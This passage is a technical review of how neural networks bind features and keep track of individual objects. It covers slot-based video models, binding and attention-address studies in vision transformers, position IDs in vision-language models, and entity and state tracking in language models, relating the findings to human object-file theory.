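Locatello and colleagues tested single images, so their slots never had to follow an object over time. In *Object Files and Schemata* (2020), Goyal, Lamb and colleagues designed a network for video that borrows directly from the theory of Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs. It stores the current state of each object in an object file and stores the rules for how objects behave in separate sets of weights called schemata. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, each ghost has its own file recording its location and velocity, but all the ghosts share two schemata, one for normal ghosts and one for scared ghosts.

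For each new frame, every file produces a query from its current state, and the files compete for regions of the image much as slots do. The network then computes how each file would change under every schema and keeps the best match. Finally, the files exchange information, which is needed when, for example, two objects collide. The files have no weights of their own, so they differ only in what they contain.

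Goyal and colleagues trained the network on videos of bouncing balls of the same colour. After seeing 15 frames, it had to predict the next 10 or 30. It made smaller errors than a standard recurrent network and an earlier modular network, and its advantage grew with more balls and longer predictions.

The network was also tested on videos in which balls rolled behind a wall. Because it had trained only on realistic videos, it should have rated impossible events as less likely. Its error was 0.34 when a ball vanished behind the wall, 0.35 when a ball changed shape there and 0.42 when a ball jumped to another place. These errors were lower than those of the best competing network (0.43, 0.39 and 0.46), but the network still often failed to tell an impossible video from a realistic one.

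Goyal and colleagues present their design as a way to distinguish types from individuals, since two balls of one type can share a schema and still have separate files. The bouncing-ball tests are weak evidence that this happens, because they score only the predicted picture. If two files swapped identical balls halfway through a video, the predicted picture, and therefore the error, could stay the same. The number of files was also fixed in advance and was at least the number of balls, with four files for scenes of three or four balls and eight for scenes of six to eight.

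### Keeping a slot on the same object

Slot methods have since moved from simple computer-generated scenes to ordinary video. According to *QASA* (2026), it helped to have the slots reconstruct a pretrained vision network's features of an image instead of its pixels. Most video methods also start each frame with the slots from the previous one, so a slot that held a dog starts as a good match to the dog. The slot can still lose the dog when something passes in front of it.

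Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, added a training objective meant to keep each slot on one object. Their system, SlotContrast, compares a slot $s^i$ in one frame with every slot in the next:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_{t-1}^i, s_t^i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_{t-1}^i, s_t^k)/\tau)}$$

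The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the formula separates good matches from poor ones. The loss is low when a slot stays similar from one frame to the next and differs from the other slots. Within one video, a network could achieve this by giving its slots very different starting values and ignoring the objects. The loss therefore also compares each slot with slots from other videos, which begin from the same starting values.

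On computer-generated videos of household objects, the score for separating objects was 49.7 without the new objective, 54.8 when the comparison stayed within one video, and 69.3 when it included other videos. The gain on real YouTube videos was smaller, from 35.3 to 38.0. The score covers a whole video, so it falls if a slot switches to a different object.

Another test used 60 videos selected because an object disappeared completely behind something and came back. SlotContrast's outline of the object overlapped the true one by an average of 21%, compared with 16% without the new objective. It often found the object again, but the overlap was low, and nothing in the design determines what a slot should do while its object is out of sight. People tracking identical items, by contrast, did as well when the items passed behind screens as when they stayed in view.

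Objects of the same category are also a problem for SlotContrast, because its pretrained features tend to group all people together, or all heads. Adding a small network that learns to make these features differ between individuals raised the YouTube score from 33.7 to 38.0. It made little difference on the household objects, which mostly belong to different categories.

SlotContrast has a fixed number of slots, which Manasyan and colleagues list among its limitations. With too many slots, a network may split one object between two of them. Training with the new objective reduced this splitting, since the number of slots in use followed the true number of objects more closely, apart from two or three slots that held background. The objective cannot help when there are too few slots. One test set has scenes with up to 23 objects, but the network had 15 slots, so in the fullest scenes some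 objects had to share a slot or had none.

### Finding an object by its appearance

In *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the difficulty with video to the decoder. In earlier systems, the decoder rebuilds each frame from the slots alone, so every slot must store its object's position as well as its appearance. When the researchers computed slots from one picture and then shifted the picture, these decoders still drew the object in its original place.

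Their own system, SemanticSlots, uses a decoder that also receives features from the frame it is rebuilding. Each slot then needs to hold only its object's appearance, and the decoder can find the matching patches wherever they are. The researchers trained it on still images, computed the slots from the first frame of a video and used the same slots for the next 36 frames. The overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell by 1.4%, compared with 14.7% and 19.5% for two older decoders.

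On YouTube videos, SemanticSlots scored 86.6% on the adjusted Rand index, compared with 46.8% for the best earlier system. Part of this gain comes from SemanticSlots being less likely to divide the background among several slots. It tends to leave some slots unused, although the researchers still fix the number of slots in advance at 7, 11 or 21. When they left the background out of the score, the gap on YouTube videos narrowed, with SemanticSlots at 77.5% and the best earlier system at 60.7%. On two sets of computer-generated videos, SemanticSlots then did slightly worse than the best earlier system.

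Slots computed only from the first frame also miss anything that enters later. In one video, a skateboarder who appeared in the fourth frame had no slot available. Recomputing the slots at every frame solves this and improves the outlines of objects that were blurred or partly hidden at the start.

SemanticSlots finds an object by its description, the method Pylyshyn rejected for human vision. Leaving location out of a slot lets it find a moving object, but also removes the information that could distinguish that object from an identical one. A slot that holds only "red square" matches two identical red squares equally well. Sabri and colleagues acknowledge that their system can confuse identical objects, and suggest that future versions should take account of how objects move.

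*Objects as Addresses* (2026), a later study from the same group, says that telling individuals apart is still a challenge for slot methods. It also reports that ordinary vision transformers, which have no object slots, can keep identical copies of an object separate.

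## How vision transformers keep objects apart

If a vision transformer without object slots learns which patches belong to the same zebra, this knowledge should appear in the relations between patches.

### Reading whether two patches belong together

Li and colleagues trained a probe to read this relation. It takes the residual-stream vectors $x$ and $y$ at two patches and estimates the probability that both patches belong to the same object:

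$$p(x,y) = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\,y + b)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ pick out a few directions in each vector. The product of the two results measures how well they match, and $\sigma$ turns this score into a probability. An attention head compares a query with a key in much the same way, so a transformer could use the same information to direct its attention. A simpler probe, which scored each patch separately and added the scores, did worse.

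Most pairs of patches in the labelled photographs came from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe's accuracy at the best layer depended on how the network had learned:

| Network | Training task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (four sizes) | Give similar outputs for different views of an image | 86.7–90.2% |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2% |
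| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a network acquires binding only from certain training tasks, since MAE barely beat the baseline.

They also used the probe's directions to isolate the part of each vector that carries this information, and shuffled that part among the patches of an image. They then retrained a module that outlines objects from the network's activations. The overlap between its outlines of individual objects and the true ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675, so the shuffled information seems to help with the task the network learned. However, the probe may not separate binding cleanly from other features, and if so, the shuffling damaged those too. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other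 tasks.

To test whether the network distinguishes individual objects, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped patches that looked alike. In the middle layers, it separated the individual objects, including the two identical cars, but near the top it grouped all the cars together. The patches' positions also became harder to read in the deeper layers. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses location to tell similar objects apart and discards it once it is no longer useful.

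### Which features go together

A network could represent that two patches belong to one object without representing that the object is both red and square. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure the second kind of knowledge. They describe a scene by a list, $O$, that records whether each possible object, such as a red square, is present. The binding information in a representation $Z$ is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about this list:

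$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

Here $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about $O$, in bits, before seeing the representation $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The researchers estimate $H(O \mid Z)$ from a probe's errors, so a weak probe would make the representation appear to contain less information about $O$ than it does.

Each test image contained 18 coloured shapes that used six colours and six shapes. Someone who knew only which colours and shapes were present would not know which 18 of the 36 possible combinations appeared. The uncertainty about the whole list was 39.9 bits. In DINOv2, the best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from the summary token, a single vector that represents the whole image, and 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the full set of patches.

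The probe for the patches had its own attention mechanism. When the object being tested for was present, the probe nearly always gave the most weight to a patch on that object. This suggests that it succeeded because the shapes did not overlap, so a patch on the red square could hold both "red" and "square" simply because the two features were in the same place. Binding was harder to read when objects hid one another. A separate test used summary vectors and computer-generated solids. Lowering the camera so that more objects overlapped reduced the share of binding information from 58.7% to 45.0%. These percentages leave out whatever the features alone could explain.

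The measure covers how features are grouped but not how objects are individuated. The list records only whether a red square is present, so a scene with two identical red squares has the same list as a scene with one. Huang and colleagues note that location usually distinguishes such objects, so it would have to count as one of their features.

### Following an outline

Neither study explains how a network determines which patches belong together. In the early twentieth century, Gestalt psychologists proposed that people group parts of a scene by rules. One rule, continuity, is that parts along an unbroken curve usually belong to the same thing. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) tested whether vision transformers also use this rule.

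They trained probes like Li's on images of two identical blobs, so the probes could not use shape or colour to tell the blobs apart. They then scrambled new images by either rotating each patch or swapping patches within the same blob. Both changes broke the outline but kept the contents of the patches. The probes did better on intact blobs but still scored far above chance on scrambled ones, so the networks must also use other cues, such as nearness. Part of the difference could arise because the probes were trained only on intact blobs.

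A further experiment avoids this problem by measuring the network's own attention. Tartaglini and Lepori slid one patch of an outline gradually out of line with its neighbours, recorded how strongly the neighbours attended to it, and divided this by the attention the same patch received when rotated. In every network they found some attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attended much more to the patch when it completed the curve. The same heads tended to respond to open curves and to photographs of objects.

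Disabling the five most sensitive heads before a given layer often hurt the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. These heads therefore seem to help produce the information the probes decode, at least in simple artificial images. In Pylyshyn's theory, early vision has to group features into clusters before an index can attach to a cluster, and heads that follow outlines could do part of this grouping.

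### Two animals of the same kind

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) reconstructed Li's test and found that only 1% of the pairs came from two objects of the same category. A probe could therefore score well by distinguishing deer from grass, without distinguishing one deer from another. It could also rely on distance, because nearby patches usually belong to the same object.

One test removes both clues. If an image contains two zebras, a positive pair consists of two patches on the same zebra, and a negative pair consists of one patch on each. For every positive pair in which the second patch is three rows down and one column to the right of the first, for example, the test includes a negative pair with the same offset. Neither knowing that both patches show a zebra nor knowing how far apart they are helps distinguish positive pairs from negative ones.

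The researchers tested eight pretrained vision transformers. They compared pairs of patches by their residual-stream vectors and by the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside each head. They chose the best layer and head on 102 images and tested them on others. The score is AUC, the probability that a random positive pair ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives .5. Before the researchers matched the offsets, distance alone scored .79.

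Residual-stream vectors barely separated the individuals, with scores from .55 to .63. In DINOv2, these vectors scored .56, compared with .64 for the values and .80 for the attention weights. All eight networks separated individuals better by their queries, keys or attention than by their values. At the same heads, the values were better at separating categories. A head can therefore distinguish two zebras in computing where to attend, while the information it retrieves is mostly that both are zebras.

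This result also complicates Li's conclusion about training. MAE did worst in Li's test but had the highest attention score of the eight networks in this study, at .81, while the network trained to name objects was among the weakest. The studies used networks of different sizes, which could explain the disagreement, but it is more likely that knowledge of categories helps a network do well on Li's test. A network trained to fill in hidden patches may learn to separate individual objects without learning much about what they are.

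### Attention addresses

To find out what these heads were doing, the researchers followed where each patch directed its attention. They call the average destination its attention address:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the row and column of patch $j$, and $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the share of patch $i$'s attention that goes to patch $j$, counting only attention to the image. If a patch gives three quarters of its attention to column 4 and the rest to column 8, its address is in column 5. The address isn't necessarily the centre of the object, or even a place that receives much attention.

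Patches on one individual tend to have similar addresses, even when they look quite different. In photographs of several people, the researchers compared different body parts, such as a head and a torso. Some pairs belonged to one person and others to two people, again with matched offsets. They ran the test on the best DINOv2 head, which is in layer 10 of 12:

| What the test compares | Numbers per patch | AUC |
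|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 768 | .651 |
| Values | 64 | .720 |
| Queries | 64 | .856 |
| Attention address | 2 | .935 |
| Full attention pattern | 196 | .945 |

The two coordinates of the address separate people almost as well as the full attention pattern does, and much better than the 768 numbers that describe the patch's content.

Patches' attention to their surroundings would give neighbours similar addresses, but this alone does not explain how well the real addresses did on the matched test, where they scored .87. When the researchers simulated heads whose attention depended only on distance, the score was .52. Addresses borrowed from a different image also scored .52.

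They then pasted two copies of the same zebra onto a photograph. The copies received separate addresses in all nine combinations of three zebras and three backgrounds. When the researchers moved one copy, its address shifted by an average of 4.7 patches and the other's shifted by about 1. Near the top of the network, Li's probe could no longer distinguish identical cars, but this head is also near the top. The two results are compatible if later layers keep individuals apart mainly through where their attention heads read.

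### Changing where a patch reads

A head's attention depends on how its queries match its keys, so the researchers looked for the part of a query that selects a region. They averaged the keys at each grid position over many images, which left mostly the information tied to location. A quadratic function of row $r$ and column $c$ accounted for 91% of the variation in these averages. When a query meets keys of this form, its score for each location is

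$$s(r,c) = a_1 r + a_2 r^2 + a_3 c + a_4 c^2 + a_5 rc$$

apart from a constant that has no effect on attention. The terms in $r$ and $c$ favour one side of the image, and the others allow the score to peak in the middle. The researchers call the five coefficients the patch's spatial request. The request indicates where the patch would read if keys contained nothing but location. It explained 62% of the variation in the actual addresses, and the rest depends on what the image contains.

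The request is part of the query, so the researchers could change it. In each of 215 photographs, they took a patch on person A and replaced the request in its query with the request from a patch on person B, changing nothing else in the image or the network. The share of attention on B minus the share on A went from −.50 to +.22, so the patch had attended more to A before the edit and attended more to B after it. Changes of the same size that left the request intact had almost no effect. The edit also reversed the selected head's preference in six of the seven other networks.

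Later heads that distinguish individuals still favoured person A after the edit, and in one of them the difference moved only from −.36 to −.25. The researchers conclude that the query controls where the edited head reads, not an identity that the network carries forward. The weak effect on later heads is unsurprising, since the edit changed one patch's query at one head and left A's other patches alone. Showing that the network depends on addresses would require changing them for a whole object at many heads, then checking whether the network's output treats it as the other object.

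Addresses also mark object boundaries poorly. Grouping patches by their requests separated individuals much better than grouping them by the network's final features (.615 against .289 on the adjusted Rand index), but the groups often included nearby background. The head seems mainly to tell one zebra from another, which is a separate problem from finding all of one zebra.

### Position IDs

The network in these experiments only processes images, so it can't answer questions about an object's colour. A vision-language model passes patch vectors from a vision transformer to a language model, which processes them together with text. Assouel and colleagues used captions that leave one object out to study how seven such models retrieve an object's features. Given an image of an orange triangle and a purple triangle, and the text "There is an orange triangle and a", the model should continue with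 "purple triangle".

They found that the models do this in three stages, each of which relies on different attention heads:

1. At the words "orange triangle", ID retrieval heads find the location of that object in the image.
2. At the last word, ID selection heads compute the location of the object that the text has not yet mentioned.
3. Feature retrieval heads use this location to fetch the object's colour and shape from its patches.

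The researchers call the location a position ID. In the model Qwen2-VL, the activations at the last word first varied with the missing object's position, most strongly in layers 18 to 21. The object's colour and shape became prominent only in layers 23 to 26.

Patching confirmed that the location has an effect of its own. Suppose the orange triangle is on the left in the original image and on the right in a second image. In the second run, the missing purple triangle is on the left, so the selection heads should produce "left". When the researchers copied the output of these heads into the first run, the model became more likely to answer "orange", the colour of the object on the left in the original image. If they had copied a colour instead of a location, the result would have been "purple". The lookback experiments on language models used the same logic.

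In an earlier version of the study, Assouel and colleagues exchanged position IDs in the image itself. They showed Qwen2-VL four objects and asked for the colour of one. They estimated the average difference between the keys at two locations, $A$ and $B$, and used it to swap the two:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k_B - k_A], \qquad k_A' = k_A + D, \qquad k_B' = k_B - D$$

If the question is about the object at $A$, the model attends to keys that carry $A$'s location, which after the swap are on the patches of the object at $B$. When the researchers changed layers 21 to 28, where the feature retrieval heads are, the model gave $B$'s colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of locations. Changing only the earlier layers had much less effect. The difference $D$ is an average over many images, so it cannot contain the features of the particular objects being swapped.

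Position IDs also work in more realistic images. In computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals, the researchers subtracted the ID for one side and added the ID for the other. With the best settings for each model, this made the model name the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time, at every stage and in all seven models. The researchers also reused IDs estimated from the captioning task for questions such as which colour is directly left of the red square. Adding the correct location's ID improved the answers of all five models that had room to improve.

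A position ID reflects an object's place among other objects as well as its patch's coordinates. The researchers placed groups of four objects in different corners of a three-by-three grid, so that one object was always in the centre of the image but its place within the group varied. In the Qwen models, that object's ID mostly reflected its place within the group, such as "lower right". This pattern was less clear in the LLaVA models.

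### How binding errors arise

To describe a missing object, a model first has to find the objects that the text mentions by their features. This is easy if only one object is red and only one is square. In a grid of nine objects showing every combination of three colours and three shapes, three objects are red and three are square, so five objects are red or square, but only one is both.

Assouel and colleagues found that position IDs were weaker when objects shared features. On grids of nine objects, Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 99% when the objects had distinct features and 89% when they had features in common. Accuracy on the harder grids rose to 94% when the activation at the last word was replaced with the average activation for the same location in the easier images. In the published version, a similar change to the selection heads of four other models recovered between a tenth and a half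 of the lost accuracy. Weak position IDs therefore cause some of the errors. The rest may arise when the model fetches features, or the averages may be imperfect substitutes for the IDs the model needed.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) traces the confusion to how models represent objects. In Qwen2.5-VL, the vector for a green T is moderately similar to those for a green L and a red T, as expected if the model builds each vector from separate parts for colour and shape. Building vectors this way lets a model represent combinations it has never seen, but also makes objects that share a feature harder to tell apart. When the model searched for a target among other objects, it attended mainly to those that shared the target's colour or shape.

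### Pointing to objects one at a time

According to Treisman, people avoid such confusion by attending to one object at a time. Some vision-language models can do something similar in the text they write. Molmo, an open model, learned to give each object's coordinates before answering questions such as how many people are in a photograph.

Molmo's training rewarded the right coordinates and did not specify where the model should attend. Haputhanthri and colleagues nevertheless found that its attention moved from object to object as it wrote. The centre of its attention matched the written coordinates most closely in layer 19. When they replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. A few heads in layer 19, which they call search heads, produced most of this effect.

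The same method showed how the model selects the next object. The model tends to go through the objects in an image in a particular order. When the researchers made it jump ahead to a later object, it continued from there and never returned to the ones it had skipped. When they sent it back to an earlier object, it resumed where it had left off instead of continuing from the earlier object. Haputhanthri and colleagues describe this as a record of the objects already counted. A simpler explanation is that the model tracks only the furthest point it has reached, since a full record would mark the skipped objects as uncounted. The model could get that point from its own written list.

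The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL to search for objects and count them. One version answered directly, and another first wrote down the position, colour and shape of each object. In the search task, both versions trained on images with a single target and were almost perfect on new single-target images. When there were more targets, which should make the search easier, only the version that first described the objects still did well. The direct version had apparently learned some regularity of the training images rather than how to search.

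In the counting task, the models were trained on images with up to 10 objects and then tested on images with 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to zero on the larger counts, while the pointing version remained accurate. Pointing has an advantage here that is unrelated to binding. The pointing version writes a numbered list of the objects and can copy the last number as its answer, whereas the direct version had never had to give an answer above 10. The search task is better evidence that pointing prevents confusion between objects. After training, the model also attended more to the target and less to objects that shared a feature with it.

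Both versions struggled to count objects in real photographs, though pointing still helped with larger numbers. The method also required thousands of written examples for each kind of task, which the researchers generated automatically. They doubt that this would be feasible for visual reasoning in general.

### Places and individuals

Attention addresses and position IDs do part of what Pylyshyn wanted from a visual index. They distinguish objects that have the same description, and a position ID from one set of images can select an object with quite different features in another set. They can therefore individuate objects without describing them, which binding vectors in text have not yet been shown to do.

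In each case, a location picks out the object. A pasted zebra's address moves with it only in the sense that the network computes a new address from a new image. If two identical zebras exchanged places against the same background, the two images would match pixel for pixel, so a network that processes one image at a time would have to produce the same addresses for both images.

Position IDs in the Qwen models are also limited because they depend on an object's place in the group. An object that stays still can receive a different ID if the objects around it change, whereas an index in Pylyshyn's theory stays on its object despite such changes.

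These models use location in a way that is closer to Nissen's account of human vision. Asked for the colour of an object with a given shape, a vision-language model uses the shape to find the location, then the location to find the colour. The experiments on addresses and position IDs used still images, so they could not separate an object from its location as the preview experiment could with its moving squares.

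## Following an entity as its properties change

When a speck in the sky turns out to be Superman, the observer keeps the same object file while correspondence, reviewing and impletion revise its contents. Video networks with object slots do something similar by carrying each slot from one frame to the next. A text transformer has no component designed for this, and it cannot change an activation it has already computed.

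### Why earlier activations stay the same

In most language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. If a story mentions an open door and someone shuts it ten sentences later, the activations at "open" are the same as if the door had stayed open. The model can record the change at a later token, such as "shut", or work out the door's state when asked about it.

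Some newer networks do overwrite what they have stored. One of them, Gated DeltaNet, keeps a matrix $S$ of fixed size and updates it at every token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $k_t$ works as a label and $v_t$ as the content stored under it. If $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are both 1 and $k_t$ has length 1, the update replaces whatever the matrix held under that label with $v_t$. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that one such layer can follow a variable that switches between two values any number of times. It also proves that an idealised attention layer can do this without overwriting anything, by attending to the most recent token that set the variable.

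In practice, one method worked better than the other on long lists. The researchers trained small models on lists of up to 256 assignments and tested them on lists of up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet still gave the right values on the longest lists. The transformers became less accurate either as soon as lists exceeded the training length or beyond about ten times that length, depending on how they encoded position.

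### A key and three boxes

Suppose a text states that a key is in box A, that Ann moves the key from box A to box B, and that she then moves the key from box B to box C. The model can store something at each mention:

| Sentence | What its tokens can record |
|---|---|
| The key is in box A | The key is in A |
| Ann moves the key from A to B | The key is now in B and came from A |
| Ann moves the key from B to C | The key is now in C and came from B |

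All three records remain at the end, and nothing at the earlier tokens marks the earlier records as out of date. To answer "Where is the key?", the model has to retrieve C and ignore A and B, which it can do by finding the latest sentence that moves the key. To answer "What is in box B?", it has to combine the sentence that puts the key there with the one that takes it away.

The task is harder if the text mentions the key only once, and Ann then moves "the contents of box A" to B and "the contents of box B" to C. The model could keep a running state, recording at the first move that B now holds the key and using that record at the second move. Or it could recompute the answer when asked about box C, tracing its contents back to B, then to A, and then to the key. Each step in the trace depends on the one before it, so a model with a fixed number of layers can follow only a limited number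 of steps this way.

Similarly, a bank can store each customer's balance and update it with every payment, or store only the list of payments and add them up when someone asks for the balance.

### Looking for a running state

Much of the research on this question uses a task that Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023, in which a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes objects being added, removed and moved. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used it to look for a running state in two models, CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. They trained probes on the last token before the answer. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in, and another predicted only whether each object was in the queried box.

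For objects that the text had mentioned, the probes for all the boxes were right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama, compared with about 12% by chance. The probes for the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Probes on the sentences that changed the boxes did not find up-to-date contents either. The model also did not seem to work through the changes in order from layer to layer, since the box's earlier contents were not readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information all at once when the question arrives.

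A simple probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, so patching, which copies activations from one text into another, is a useful check. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) used texts in which box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. Each text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. If the model updated all the boxes at the swap, the activations at the end of the swap sentence should carry the new arrangement. Patching those activations affected mainly the box mentioned in the question. Patching the activations just before the answer had a stronger effect, whichever box the question was about.

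The researchers also copied the attention patterns of a small group of heads to the original text from a second text, in which the answer was the first object listed. The score for "rabbit", the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. When the second text differed from the original only in its objects, the score for its answer, "egg", rose by just 0.26. These heads therefore select a place in the text and do not carry the object itself, much as in a lookback. The model apparently keeps the original pairs unchanged and, when asked about R, looks up what the text first put in S.

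This is good evidence against a full update at the swap, though the model records something about the swap before the question. The main experiments used only three boxes and one swap, but the results were similar with more boxes and a second, irrelevant swap.

A model can also combine changes without storing the state after each one. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to give the order of three or five objects after every step in a series of 100 rearrangements. Some models learned to combine the rearrangements $a_0, a_1, \ldots$ in a tree:

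$$a_0a_1a_2a_3a_4a_5a_6a_7 = \big((a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)\big)\big((a_4a_5)(a_6a_7)\big)$$

One layer combines neighbouring pairs of rearrangements, the next combines those results in pairs, and so on, so eight rearrangements need three rounds instead of eight. Other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined the rearrangements in a similar tree. The researchers found no sign that any model went through the rearrangements one by one.

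The models gave the correct order after every step without keeping a running state. They computed the order after step eight by combining a summary of steps one to four with a summary of steps five to eight, rather than by updating the order after step seven. Each summary describes a change, such as "the first and third objects trade places", rather than the objects' positions. The study leaves open whether models do the same with ordinary language. Tang's team found no such build-up of summaries across layers, perhaps because their texts named each object whenever it moved, so the model could find it by name.

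### Removing an object

Recomputation must account for objects that have been removed. When a text says that a jar was taken out of a box, the model can still use the earlier sentence that said it was put there, so something has to stop the model from answering "jar". Tang and colleagues found a signal in the removal sentence, which they call a remove tag, that makes the model less likely to name the object later. Probes could detect the tag at both the object's word and the box number. Erasing it at the object's word made the model name the object again, while erasing it at the box number had no effect.

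The tag that the model uses therefore seems to mean "the jar is gone" and not "the jar is gone from box 2". In the original task this makes no difference, because there is only one object of each kind. The researchers wrote new texts where it does, and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object:

| New text | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a hat from a box that never held it, while the hat is in another box | 84% | 49% |
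| Removes a pill from one box, while another box also holds a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Removes a peach and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag fixed 73% of CodeLlama's errors with the two pills, but only 24% of those with the peach, where the model also has to account for which event came later.

The two pills are the closest text equivalent to two identical red squares. They share a description, and only their boxes and histories distinguish them. When CodeLlama loses both pills after the text removes one, it is treating information about an individual as information about a type. The larger model made this mistake about half as often, so recomputation does not make it inevitable.

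### Interference from outdated values

If old records remain available, they may interfere with new ones. Psychologists call this proactive interference, and Wang and Sun (2025) tested for it in language models in *Unable to Forget*. Their texts gave each of 46 keys (categories such as "landform") between 3 and 400 values in turn. The texts mixed updates to different keys together, and the model had to give the last value of every key.

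Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates $n$:

$$A(n) \approx a - b\log n$$

Accuracy therefore fell about as much from 10 to 20 updates as from 100 to 200. With 400 updates per key, almost all the medium-sized models scored close to zero, while the largest models still did fairly well. When the models were wrong, they mostly gave an outdated value for the right key. These values came from just before the correct one when there were few updates, and from further back as the number of updates grew. Eventually the models also gave values that had never appeared.

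Attention could produce this kind of decline. If a head scores the current value 3 points higher than each outdated one, the attention formula gives the current value 91% of the weight when there are 2 outdated values, 50% when there are 20, and 5% when there are 399. *Learning to Forget* (2026) argues similarly that every stored entry takes part in every attention computation and that the model cannot inhibit selected entries. The claim about inhibition goes too far, since a head can give an entry almost no weight. But the entry never disappears, and many small weights add up.

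The number of keys the model has to report at once must also matter. In another experiment, Wang and Sun changed only this number and kept the text the same length. One Llama 4 model was almost perfect with two keys and less than 5% accurate with all 46, although each key had just as many outdated values in both cases.

Telling the models to forget a key's earlier values barely helped, and many of their wrong answers were then values from just before the instruction. It worked better to insert a fake exchange in which the user asked for all the values and the assistant gave them, as if that task were finished. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates per key as it normally did with 30 to 45. The model could therefore discount old values that were still in the text if they seemed to belong to a previous task.

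*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models, earlier information disrupted memory for later information (proactive interference) more than the reverse. Studies of people learning pairs of items typically find the opposite. The pattern suggests that the models do not overwrite their records, because a system that did would lose the old values, which would then cause little interference.

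The tests in *Unable to Forget* ended in May 2025, and newer models handle overwritten values much better. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all four did well on this task even in long texts, though with about five variables rather than the 46 keys used in the earlier test. The same models fell to chance on texts of between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens when variables changed by instructions such as "add 5 to x" or "swap x and y". To follow "add 5 to x", a model needs the previous value of x, which it can ignore when the text says "x is now 5".

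### Stories and scores

People also have difficulty tracking changes in a text. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave 48 people short stories about objects that move between places. The simplest stories had one object that stayed in one place, and the hardest had three objects moving among three places. The language models in the study also read stories with four objects and four places. When people had to type where an object ended up, their accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest. Their accuracy did not depend significantly on how recently the story had mentioned the object.

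A Pythia model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people when judged by comparing the probabilities it gave to right and wrong places. Two models with around 70 billion parameters were almost perfect on every kind of story. Models also succeeded when the stories used made-up words, so their success did not depend on familiar objects.

The comparison favours the models in one respect, because a model can attend to every word of the story as it answers. People had 40 seconds to read the story before the question, so they probably answered from memory. The results show that models can find an object's current location more reliably than people do, but not that they keep a record of its location while processing the story.

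Adding up changes is harder for models. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the starting scores of three people and a list of gains, losses and transfers. The models had to give one person's final score in at most 16 tokens, which left little room for intermediate steps. They were right on 84.9% of single sums but only 31.7% of lists with three to seven updates. Accuracy fell from 44.4% with three updates to 0.8% with 100.

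Some of these failures had nothing to do with tracking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on the main test because it ran out of tokens every time, and it got every item right with a higher token limit. But with 100 updates, 329 of the 360 responses contained a single number as instructed, and only 3 of those were correct. The models also did worse on later states, correctly giving a score's value after its first change 53.3% of the time and after its third change 30.0% of the time.

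Hou and colleagues point out that final answers cannot show whether a model keeps a running score or recomputes it. In their main test, the order of the updates does not matter because the final score is the starting score plus all the changes, so a model could add them up at the end. Some errors may also come from the arithmetic.

### Writing the steps down

The same models were right 88.0% of the time when they had 512 tokens and instructions to write out their steps. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, found a larger effect with rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters gave the right order after two rearrangements in 3 of 100 cases. Its answers typically repeated the second rearrangement. When it wrote out its steps, it was right in 96 cases.

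Writing out its steps gives the model a running state without changing any old activations. If it writes "the key is now in box B", later tokens can attend to that line, and the model can start from it when the key moves again. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats reasoning tokens as the place where a model keeps the state of its computation. Tang's team add that short steps also help because the signals linking changes to particular boxes weaken over long texts.

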